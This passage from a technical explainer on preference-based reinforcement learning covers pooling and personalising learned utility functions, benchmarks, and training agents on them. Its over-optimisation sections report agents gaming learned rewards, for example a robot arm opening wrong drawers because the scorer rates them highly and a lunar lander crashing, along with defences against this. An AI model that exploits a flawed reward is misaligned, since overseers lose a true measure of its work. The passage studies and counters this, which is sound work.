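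If every group answers every question, an exact method is to keep only the unanimous answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that everyone picks A rather than B, given that they all agree, equal the sum of their individual leads, where a lead is A's utility minus B's. For a panel of three office workers who each favour A by 3 and two aisle workers who each favour B by 10, that sum is 3 × 3 − 2 × 10 = −11, five times the average of −2.2. The unanimous answers therefore correctly favour B, but this panel would agree only about once in 9,400 attempts.

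Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that skip the utility function, like direct preference optimization, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three groups, any such method guaranteed to find the best policy must discard every answer on which the groups disagree. In a test with three simulated groups that preferred different reply lengths, training on unanimous answers raised the fitted utility function's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers redrew each panel's answers until the panel agreed, so these figures don't account for the discarded answers.

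A program can use all the answers by fitting a separate utility function to each group of annotators, averaging the functions, and relabeling the comparisons with the average. This takes more training and storage, and each group must give enough answers to fit its function. Someone also has to know which group each annotator belongs to, or infer it from the answers.

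## Learning a utility function for each person

Averaging people's utilities makes sense when everyone has to use the same route. A chatbot or a household robot can behave differently for each user, so it could follow a utility function fitted to that user alone. But one person gives few answers, and a neural network can have millions of weights to fit. Even with only two weights, 11 answers about each of two pairs of routes left the supervisor's utilities very uncertain. Practical methods therefore also use other people's answers, and they differ in which parts of the utility function are shared and which are fitted to each person.

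| Design | What people share | What is personal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Nothing | The whole function |
| Shrinkage | An average fit | A limited departure from the average |
| Groups | One utility function per group | The probability of belonging to each group |
| Base utilities | Several utility functions | The weight on each one |
| User vectors | An encoder and one adaptable utility function | A short list of numbers |
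| Examples in context | A model that reads examples | The examples |

### Shrinkage towards the average

Shrinkage fits a quantity to one person's answers, then moves the estimate part of the way towards the population average:

shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the quantity across people, and V is the squared standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose the staff's penalties for a near-miss average 2 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate from a new worker's answers is 5 minutes, with a standard error of 2. Then ω is 0.2 and the shrunk estimate is 2.6 minutes. If further answers reduce the standard error to 0.5 and still point to 5 minutes, ω rises to 0.8 and the shrunk estimate to 4.4.

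Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this idea to PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Raj fitted one utility function to everyone's preferences, then gave each of 1,394 people a personal slope and offset to convert its scores into ratings. Using the same conversion for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points on held-out ratings. Fitting each person's conversion separately reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3. Shrinkage had a larger advantage over separate conversions when ratings were scarce. It did worse than the common conversion at around three ratings per person but better from five onwards, while separate conversions needed about 20 to match the common one.

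Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which reflect how generous a person's ratings are. A positive slope and an offset can't change which of two replies scores higher, so accuracy in predicting preferences stayed at 68.3%. To predict different choices for different people, a method has to personalise something they disagree about, such as the penalty for a near-miss.

### Groups, and how one answer changes the odds

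If people's tastes fall into a few groups, the program only has to work out which group a new user belongs to. Suppose half the staff are hurried and count a near-miss as half a minute of extra travel, while the other half are cautious and count it as four minutes. These are the two penalties from the section on choosing questions. A hurried worker therefore picks route B over A 7.6% of the time, and a cautious worker 73.1%.

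A new worker picks B. By Bayes' rule, the program multiplies each group's prior probability by the chance that the group would give this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(cautious | B) = (0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.076) = 0.91.

After a second choice of B, the probability is 0.99. If the worker then picks A, it falls back to 0.96. Two or three answers are enough here because the groups differ so much and the program already has a model of each group's preferences.

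Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learn the groups' utility functions from the data. They fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models,

P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ P(group k | prompt) × σ(Uₖ(A) − Uₖ(B)),

where the engineer chooses the number of groups. A second stage adjusts the group probabilities using a small number of answers that come with context, such as a user's instructions or history. It multiplies each group's probability by the chance of the observed answer raised to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. With T = 1, this is Bayes' rule. A small network then learns to predict the adjusted probabilities from the context.

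They also prove that when groups differ enough, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that more data can't remove. In the warehouse, the best pooled prediction is that 60% of workers pick A, which gives an average logistic loss of 0.67. A program given each worker's group would have a loss of 0.43. A mixture needs some evidence about the individual to close this gap. The first stage trains on anonymous pairs, which hide many differences between people, and in two of its three datasets the disagreements come from different rating criteria. The resulting groups may therefore correspond more to criteria such as helpfulness than to kinds of people.

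Groups work badly for people who fall between them. Suppose a worker treats a near-miss as two minutes and so picks A 73% of the time. As the worker gives more answers, a program that assumes everyone belongs to one of the two groups will assign a higher and higher probability to the hurried group, because that group's 92% is the closer match, even though its penalty is wrong for this worker.

### Shared base utilities with personal weights

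Base utilities can represent people in between. The program learns several utility functions from everyone's answers and gives each person a weighted combination:

U(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x).

Everyone shares the basis functions φ, but each person has their own weights *w*. If the two basis functions are the hurried and the cautious utility functions, weights of 0.57 and 0.43 produce a near-miss penalty of two minutes. Because the basis functions are shared, modeling a new user requires only a few weights, however large the networks that compute φ are.

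In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) trace this design to two methods from 2025, LoRe and PReF. They criticise both for estimating each person's weights without using what is known about how weights vary across people, and for giving a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty. In their tests on simulated users with widely varying tastes, PReF predicted 94.4% of held-out answers correctly for people in its training data but only 81.1% for new people. A model fitted to pooled data predicted about 90% correctly for both groups.

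### User vectors

Much of the work on learned user vectors builds on variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The method requires only a record of which answers came from the same person, not a list of groups or any personal details.

The method has two networks. The encoder takes several of one person's comparisons, including which item the person chose, and produces a probability distribution over the user vector *z*. This is a normal distribution with a mean and a spread for each number in the vector, so a person who has given few or conflicting answers can have a wide one. The second network computes a utility from an item and a vector together, and the usual response model applies:

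P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(U(A, z) − U(B, z)).

During training, the program picks a person, encodes some of that person's answers, draws a vector from the resulting distribution and uses it to predict the person's choices. Both networks learn together by maximising

E[log P(answers | z)] − β KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)),

averaged over people. The first term measures how well the vector predicts the answers. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution, p is a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. The constant β sets the size of this penalty, which discourages the encoder from memorising details of a few answers.

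Suppose the vector is a single number that is positive for cautious workers and negative for hurried ones. If the encoder gives a worker a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is

½ (1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) = 0.82.

Knowing a worker's group lowers the average loss on a choice between A and B by 0.25. With β = 1, the vector is therefore worth its penalty if it helps to predict at least four such answers.

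A policy can take the vector as an extra input. Poddar and colleagues train it on many vectors drawn from p, so that it learns a range of behaviours. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers a vector from the answers, and the policy adapts without further training. In a simulated maze where users wanted the agent to reach different places, a policy trained on pooled answers settled on a wrong goal. The policy with user vectors did nearly as well as one that was given each user's goal. Choosing the questions expected to provide the most information about the vector gave the same performance with half as many questions.

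The researchers also tested how well each method predicted users' preferences between language-model replies. One simulated user judged replies by helpfulness and the other by honesty. The researchers kept only pairs of replies on which the two users disagreed. With the small model GPT-2, the pooled fit predicted 50% of preferences correctly and variational preference learning 75%. With four criteria, which sometimes agreed, accuracy was 53% and 61% respectively. Each user had answered two to eight questions. Selecting disputed pairs makes the pooled fit look as bad as possible, but it fairly tests whether the encoder can tell the users apart.

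### Unequal scales between users

Because comparisons don't fix the scale of utilities, two users with equally strong feelings can be assigned very different utilities. Poddar and colleagues found that the fitted scales varied greatly between vectors, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. If one user's utilities run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, the policy will mostly learn to satisfy the second user.

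Their solution is to replace each utility with the average probability that this user would prefer the item to others in the data:

U′(A, z) = average over B of P(A preferred to B | z).

This is the Borda count from the previous section, applied to one person. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it improved the trained policies, but it compresses large differences. For a cautious worker, D leads B by 6 units of utility and B leads A by 1. Comparing each of routes A to D with the other three gives scores of about 1.00 for D, 0.49 for B and 0.26 for A, so D's lead over B is only about twice B's lead over A. The scores preserve the order of single items, but an agent that adds them up over many steps, or gambles between outcomes, may choose differently than it would with the original utilities.

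### When the vector carries no information

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the encoder often produces nearly the same vector for everyone, a problem called posterior collapse in research on similar networks that generate images or text. The utility network then predicts answers from the items alone, so the method in effect fits one utility function to everyone's pooled answers.

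A simple test for collapse is to reverse every choice in one person's comparisons and pass the result to the encoder. The reversed choices represent someone with exactly the opposite preferences, so the vector should change. In a training run that had collapsed, it didn't. In a successful run, the mean of the vector changed sign while its spread stayed the same. Both runs used the same simple set of simulated preferences about pets, but the collapsed run used a larger language model.

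Kim and Kim suggest that unclear answers are hard to compress into a vector, and that the utility network can fit much of the data without one. The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty in the objective also causes the vectors to collapse. With two simulated criteria and the smaller model, the vectors collapsed completely at the weakest penalty (β = 0.0000003) and were mostly active when it was ten times stronger. With four criteria, they collapsed at all three strengths the researchers tried.

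The proposed fix, swap-guided preference learning, has three parts. The first adds a term to the loss that pushes a person's vector and the reversed person's vector to have opposite means and equal spreads. The main part of this term is ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)), where μ and μ′ are the two means and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. The second reshapes the normal distribution into a more flexible one, using the information that changes under reversal to shift the vector and the information that doesn't to stretch it. The third lets the vector rescale the features of each item, so the vector can have more influence when a person's preferences are clear.

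The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred item correctly. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Simulated users | Model size | Pooled fit | Original user vectors | Repaired user vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tastes in pets | 3 | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two tastes in pets | 8 | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two criteria for replies | 3 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two criteria for replies | 8 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
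| Four criteria for replies | 3 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four criteria for replies | 8 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The results with two criteria show that avoiding collapse isn't enough. About 90% of the numbers in the original vectors varied between users in those runs, yet the predictions were no better than those of the pooled fit. The vectors differed, but not in ways that helped. (The pooled fit scored 62% here and 50% in the 2024 tests with the same two criteria, so the scores in the two papers aren't comparable.)

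With four criteria and the larger model, the first part of the repair had no effect on its own. The second part alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, and the two together raised it to 62.1%. The third part mattered more when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers. In that test, the smaller model reached 61.4% with all three parts and 58.1% without the third. These tests gave the encoder up to eight answers per person. With only two to four, most of the benefit disappeared, and the repaired method scored 58.1% against 56.9% for the pooled fit.

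### Combining vectors with base utilities

Lee and colleagues address the same weakness by combining an encoder with base utilities. Their encoder turns each of a person's answers into a normal distribution and combines these distributions, giving more weight to the narrower ones. Each base utility also has a position and a spread in the same space, and it gets more weight the closer it is to the person. The program's estimate for someone who has given only one answer therefore starts from patterns it learned from other people.

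The method also makes predictions more cautious when the bases disagree. Let *m* be the weighted average of the leads that the bases give to the first item, and *v* the variance of those leads. The predicted probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

Suppose a worker's weights are split evenly between the hurried and cautious bases. One basis gives A a lead of 2.5 over B and the other gives it a lead of −1, so the mean lead *m* is 0.75 and the variance *v* is 3.06. Accounting for the variance lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 68% to 62%, close to the 60% that would be right if the worker were equally likely to belong to either group.

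Estimating a new person's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient steps, not counting the time the language model needs to process the answers.

### Inference from examples in context

A transformer can also take a person's previous answers as input and predict the next one directly, with no user vector. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a very simple version with one layer. Given N example answers, it predicts that the person will prefer the first item in a new pair with probability

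σ((1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x).

Here *x* is the difference in features between the two new items, xᵢ is the difference between the two items in example *i*, and yᵢ is +1 if the person chose the first item and −1 otherwise. The matrix W is learned by training on other people and then held fixed. The model averages the chosen item's features minus the rejected item's across the examples, then applies W to this average to get the person's weights.

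The average understates strong preferences. Suppose half the examples compare routes that differ only by one minute, and the other half compare routes that differ only by one near-miss. A cautious worker avoids the extra minute 73% of the time and the near-miss 98% of the time. The margins over the opposite choice are 46 and 96 percentage points, so a rule that treats both features alike estimates that a near-miss is as bad as 2.1 extra minutes, when the correct figure is 4. Doubling the weight on near-misses would roughly correct this estimate, but would produce a wrong one for a worker who considers a near-miss only as bad as one extra minute.

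Sun and colleagues prove that even with unlimited examples, this model gets some people's choice probabilities wrong. They claim in their introduction that adaptation from two-way choices is impossible even for expressive transformers, which is more than they prove. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the features vary enough, unlimited comparisons determine the weights, so a more flexible model could in principle recover them. Sun and colleagues propose including response times as evidence of how strong each preference is. They report improvements on synthetic data and on data from human decision-making experiments, although response times did not help with the crowdworkers in the ResponseRank study.

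### Predictions for simulated and real people

Lee and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested several designs on the same data with the same small language model. The table gives the share of held-out answers each method predicted correctly, first for people in the training data and then for new people.

| Method | Simulated users, very varied tastes | People comparing summaries | People comparing chatbot replies (PRISM) |
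|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 90.3% / 90.5% | 61.5% / 60.4% | 60.0% / 60.2% |
| Original user vectors | 86.4% / 86.9% | 58.7% / 56.7% | 59.6% / 58.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% / 88.6% | 62.3% / 61.0% | 60.4% / 59.7% |
| Encoder with base utilities | 95.6% / 95.1% | 63.3% / 62.4% | 62.1% / 61.6% |

The training data for the summaries included 150 comparisons from each person, while PRISM participants had an average of 5.7 conversations each. The best method beat the pooled fit by about five percentage points on simulated users but by only about two on real people. The original user vectors did worse than the pooled fit everywhere. Perhaps real people's tastes differ less than those of simulated users, or their answers are too inconsistent for any method to predict much better. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same person the same questions more than once.

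The encoder with base utilities was also better calibrated. On PRISM, the average gap between its predicted and actual success rates was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled fit. Its lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when new users had given only one answer.

### The benchmark behind the 75.9% figure

Raj supports the case for personal models by reporting that leading reward models score at most 75.9% on a per-user benchmark. The figure comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user, together with criteria describing what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one reply that met the criteria and one that avoided them. The researchers then tested whether various models preferred the reply that met the criteria.

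Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 75.9% on lifestyle questions, 75.5% on society and culture, and 72.4% on arts and entertainment, but it had also written the pairs it was judging. More importantly, the models had no information about the user, so their scores measure how often the reply that seems better in general is also the one that suits the user, not how well a model learns a person's tastes.

General quality gave some indication of which reply was chosen, since human raters scored the chosen replies at 4.9 or more out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6. When another language model received the users' criteria, its judgments agreed with people's ratings on 97.5% of pairs, so the hard part is finding out what a user wants. Adding the user's earlier questions to the input made the reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn those questions into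 a list of likely criteria recovered the loss and often led to better scores than using no history.

The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test learning from a person's previous answers. Its results are also weak evidence of which reward model will train the best chatbot. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chatbots trained with them was 0.37, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

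*P-GenRM* (2026) reports an almost identical figure, 75.92%, on one part of PersonalRewardBench, a different benchmark with a similar name. A personalised model achieved that score by generating several scoring schemes for the user and combining their results. It scored 68.1% on the other part of the benchmark.

### When personalisation fails

A program can only treat a new user who has answered no questions as average. The first few answers can make predictions worse, as Raj found at around three ratings, so the program should keep using the pooled function until it has enough evidence. How many answers that takes depends on the method and on how much people differ.

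Changing tastes cause the opposite problem, because the program has too much old evidence. Suppose a worker picks A over B ten times, then sees an accident and becomes cautious. With the two groups above, the worker would have to pick B six times in a row before the program gave the cautious group the higher probability. Giving older answers less weight would speed this up, but it would also make the estimates noisier for people whose tastes haven't changed. Tastes were fairly stable in Raj's data. When he fitted the conversions to the earlier 80% of ratings and predicted the later 20%, shrinkage still reduced the error by 7.6%, compared with 8.6% for a random split. But this doesn't show what would happen over several years.

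The shared part can't express some people's tastes. In Lee and colleagues' version, the weights on the bases can't be negative and must add up to 1. With the hurried and cautious bases, the highest possible penalty for a near-miss is therefore four minutes, even for a worker who considers it as bad as a ten-minute delay. If a worker cares about battery use and neither base includes it, no choice of weights can represent that preference. An engineer can add more bases, but the program learns them from the people in its training data, so they may still not cover a rare taste.

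Shrinkage can also make predictions less accurate for unusual people. Raj's method improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%. It moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, and Raj warns that these people may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Demographic information was a poor substitute for personal data. Of the six characteristics tested, only gender had a statistically reliable link to people's offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

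### Harmful and mistaken preferences

A utility function learned from one person can reinforce preferences that other people's answers would have offset. Suppose a manager who never walks through the aisles keeps choosing the faster routes. A robot that adapts to this manager will have more near-misses with workers on foot. Users can also harm themselves. Someone who believes a false health claim may prefer replies that agree with it, and a chatbot that learns this preference will strengthen the belief.

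Pooling, though, fails as a safeguard whenever the majority shares the harmful preference. It can also cause harm, as when the admissions chatbot left out the Pell Grant. A utility function learned for each student could have identified those who wanted that information.

Developers could personalise only part of the utility function. In the warehouse, everyone affected could help set the penalty for near-misses, and each manager could then choose how to trade time against battery use. This works when the criteria are separate and named. It is harder with learned base utilities, since one of them might combine a taste for short replies with a tolerance for risky advice. Someone also has to decide which preferences count as personal.

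Poddar and colleagues suggest that user vectors could improve safety, because a chatbot could decline to answer while it is uncertain what a user wants. This might help with ambiguous requests, but if a person consistently prefers harmful replies, the encoder will have little uncertainty about their preferences. Shrinkage moderates extreme preferences, but it affects harmless rare preferences as well as dangerous ones.

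Comparisons alone often can't show whether someone has an unusual taste or a mistaken belief. A user who prefers a reply with a false health claim may believe the claim or just like the reply's friendlier tone. Developers could handle some of these cases by having people who know the subject judge accuracy, and using each user's comparisons only for matters such as tone and length.

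## Training the agent on the learned utility and testing the result

Training an agent on a learned utility function tests the function more severely than fitting it does. The agent searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find behaviour that the function overrates, including behaviour that no annotator has seen.

### Training while the utility function changes

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how they use past experience. On-policy algorithms collect a batch of behaviour from the current policy, make the actions that turned out well more likely, and discard the batch. Off-policy algorithms keep every step in a store called a replay buffer and use it again and again to estimate the long-run value of each action,

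Q(s, a) ≈ U(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′.

In PBRL, U changes whenever new answers arrive, so scores stored in the buffer go out of date. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which need much more experience. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes how PEBBLE, an off-policy method from the same year, solves it by rescoring all of the agent's past experience after every update to U.

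Suppose the warehouse robot drives route A (10 minutes, 2 near-misses) when the fitted penalty for a near-miss is 0.5, and the program stores a total of −11 in its buffer. New answers then raise the penalty to 2, and the robot tries route D (11 minutes, no near-misses), which also scores −11. The stored totals are equal, although D is 3 units better under the current function. Rescoring A to −14 corrects this without anyone having to judge A again.

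In tests by Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE beat an updated version of the 2017 method in most environments, with the largest gains on robot-arm tasks. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the tests don't show how much of the gain came from rescoring.

PEBBLE also has the agent explore before the annotator compares any clips, rewarding it for visiting a wide range of states. A random policy produces clips that all look alike, so comparing them reveals little about the annotator's preferences. After exploration, the first clips the annotator compares show more varied behaviour.

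The agent then improves by relying on the utility function's scores for behavior that annotators haven't compared. Suppose annotators have only seen a two-legged robot stumble, and they prefer the clips in which it gets further forward. The fitted function gives higher scores to forward movement, so the agent looks for ways to move faster. It may end up running or sliding along on its knees, although nobody has judged either.

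### When the score rises and the quality falls

As training raises the score, the agent moves away from the behaviour that people compared and towards behaviour that the learned utility function scores too highly. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) illustrates the cause with a function that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

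In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in language models, with one utility function standing in for people and others fitted to its answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises their result. When a program generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the true quality is roughly

quality = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K.

Here K, which grows with n, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and d₀, d₁ and d₂ are constants. Quality peaks at K = (d₁/2d₂)² and falls back to its starting value at four times that divergence.

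Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a version that is harder to notice because real success also rose. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a neural network trained with comparisons of trajectories. Robometer takes eight images from an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot followed the instruction. The table shows how often the robot opened the middle drawer and how often it opened a wrong one instead.

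| Policy | Right drawer, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of success | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained on a corrected Robometer score | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

An engineer watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. The real-robot figures are less precise because they come from 120 trials per policy type, but in both settings the gap in wrong-drawer failures between the second and third rows is too large to be due to chance.

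Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the expected score minus β times the divergence K. The best policy then produces each trajectory τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(U(τ) / β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. When β is large, so that training changes little, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little.

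As a rough estimate, if every attempt gets the average score for its type and β is 0.5, the formula predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. This is fairly close to what happened, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures on average.

When the learned utility gives its highest scores to the mistaken behaviour, strong optimisation replaces even successful attempts with that behaviour, so the real success rate falls. This happened in two runs of a restricted version of the experiment, in which the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise to steer the arm.

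### Fresh comparisons

The most direct defence is to keep collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour as it trains. Bewley and Lecue had one person give about 600 comparisons while an agent learned to cross a maze, and did the same for a simulated lunar lander. When they collected all the comparisons during the first 100 attempts and then froze the utility function, the learned score stayed high but the true score gradually fell. The lander's function rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent came down too fast and crashed.

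They then spread the same number of answers over two to three times as many attempts. The new function penalised a fast descent, the true scores didn't fall, and both agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Each result comes from a single run with one annotator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models, where repeated refitting on new answers slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

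### Caution where the utility is uncertain

Another defence is to fit several utility functions and distrust a score when they disagree. Suppose three functions score a new shortcut at −5, −6 and −19, and all score route D at −11. The shortcut has the better average, −10, but its lowest score is far worse. An agent that compares routes by their lowest scores stays on route D until someone has judged the shortcut.

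Combining utility functions fails when they share a mistake. RoboReward-8B, a second scoring model that Luo and colleagues tested, gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging its scores with Robometer's would still have rewarded the wrong drawer. *PIRA* (2025) lists more elaborate ways to estimate uncertainty and describes them as often complex and hard to apply.

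### Limits on how far the policy may move

Engineers can also keep the agent close to its starting policy, either with the penalty β or with a fixed budget for K. The right limit should depend on how much is known about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work this out for a simple model of a chatbot whose possible replies vary in quality with a standard deviation of σ. After M comparisons, the gain over the starting policy is at most

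σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given reply suits a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the model assumes that judging some replies reveals nothing about the others.

The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the budget and raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

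An experiment tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human annotators. The highest true quality achievable with each fitted utility function closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest fitted model. Plain log M fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. The close fit is a little surprising, because real utility functions do generalise from one reply to another. The experiment only selected or reweighted existing replies, so it doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

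Taranovic and colleagues found a similar relationship on three robot-arm tasks. They varied the share of the recorded data that carried most of the weight when the agent learned by imitation. With 500 comparisons, a share of about 10% worked best, but with 50, the agent did better when it stayed closer to the recordings as a whole.

A limit doesn't correct the score, though. In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures increased steadily with K, so a tighter limit would only have slowed them. Luo and colleagues corrected the score instead. After each attempt, the program returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, redrew the images and had Robometer score the new images. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked like one where little had happened, and its average score fell to 0.19, below the average for all attempts. The method needs a simulator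 for training, but the resulting policies also did well on the real robot.

### Fitted on segments, used step by step

Annotators compare segments, but most reinforcement learning algorithms require the utility of single steps. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in PBRL, because the comparisons constrain only the segments' total utilities.

In the earlier example, step utilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 fit an answer as well as 2, 0 and 0. Suppose an agent learns by imitating recorded actions, each weighted by the exponential of its score. Using single steps, the weights are 1.5, 2.5 and 2.0 with the first set of utilities but 7.4, 1 and 1 with the second. PAWS, which uses segment totals, avoids this by maximising

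Σ exp(A(segment) / λ) log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over every recorded action, A(segment) is the total advantage of the segment that contains it, and λ controls how selective the agent is. With λ = 1, every action gets a weight of 7.4 under both sets, so the arbitrary division among steps no longer matters.

This would explain why totals did better than single steps in the earlier tests. Two further tests support it. In the first, agents trained on single-step scores did sharply worse as the compared segments grew from one step to about 16. In the second, the researchers fitted one advantage function to segments of 64 steps, then cut the segments into shorter pieces only when training the policy. Success fell from 78% with the full 64 steps to 76% with pieces of 32 steps, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8.

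Ten people each gave 50 answers per task. The two versions of PAWS succeeded at opening a door 82% and 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best competing method. Their lead at pressing a button was only one or two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sliding window instead. It scores each step by the utility of the most recent steps, using a window as long as the segments that people compared. The utility function therefore always receives inputs of the length it was trained on, but a good action can still get a poor score because of what came before it.

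Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can need far more attempts to learn from total rewards than from a reward for each step. They construct a two-step task in which the agent already knows how the environment responds. The number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of features if it observes only total rewards, but only with the square of that number if it observes a reward for each step.

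Many tasks are much easier than this. Chen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for them and extend it to comparisons. The algorithm estimates the utilities and the long-run values together. Fitting the utilities first and then using them to explore can fail completely, because an agent guided by a wrong function may never visit the states where it could learn that the function is wrong.

### Training without a separate utility function

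Some methods avoid these problems by fitting the policy directly to the answers. Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the regret model. If the best policy is one that scores well while staying somewhat random, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability. The advantages in the regret model can then give way to log probabilities:

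P(A preferred to B) = σ(α Σ_A log π(a | s) − α Σ_B log π(a | s)),

where each sum covers the actions in one segment and α sets the scale. Suppose a policy gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and those in segment B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. The products are 0.40 and 0.08, so with α = 1 the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.40/0.48, or 83%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the recorded answers, with no reinforcement learning at all.

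On the ten robot-arm tasks of Taranovic and colleagues, contrastive preference learning succeeded 68% of the time with 500 comparisons, compared with 57% for plain imitation and 74% for a method that fits a separate utility function with a transformer. With 50 comparisons, contrastive preference learning succeeded 43% of the time and imitation 46%. The simulated annotators judged segments by their advantages, as the method assumes, so a wrong model of how annotators choose can't explain the result.

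*SP3O* (2026) handles cases that direct preference optimization wasn't designed for, where chance affects the outcome and segments start in different states. The program collects several answers about each pair of segments and converts the share favouring each one into a difference in utility. If 40 of 50 answers favour the first segment, its utility is higher by log(40/10), or about 1.4. The program then makes the actions in better segments more likely, with a cap on how much the probabilities can change at once.

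Longer segments provide fewer independent comparisons for the same viewing time, while shorter ones depend more on the annotator guessing what happens next. In simulated tests, the best length increased with the number of steps the annotator could view. On three walking and swimming tasks, at least one of three segment lengths beat the competing methods at the longest time horizon. None of the competing methods fitted a separate utility function, so the tests don't show whether doing without one is an advantage.

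The method also needs answers throughout training. For runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, the experiment's settings give 900 pairs per update, with 50 answers per pair, for 100 updates. That is 4.5 million simulated answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues used about 700 per robot task.

Skipping the utility function removes one network and the errors that arise when the agent's training exploits it, but it doesn't remove over-optimisation. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, direct preference optimization shows the same rise and fall in quality, sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

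It also leaves the engineer with no utilities to inspect or reuse. The penalties for minutes and near-misses would still apply in a different warehouse, but a policy contains only the actions that suited the old one. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that reuse helps. They fitted a utility function to 100 human answers on each of a few robot tasks, then used it as the starting point for a new task with no human answers. Without the fitted function, the agent learned more slowly, performed worse at the end, or both.

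### Testing the utility function

The easiest test is to measure accuracy on held-out comparisons. An engineer sets some answers aside before fitting and counts how many the function predicts correctly. A perfect score isn't always possible, because if the supervisor's answers on a pair split 73 to 27, no function can predict more than 73% of them correctly.

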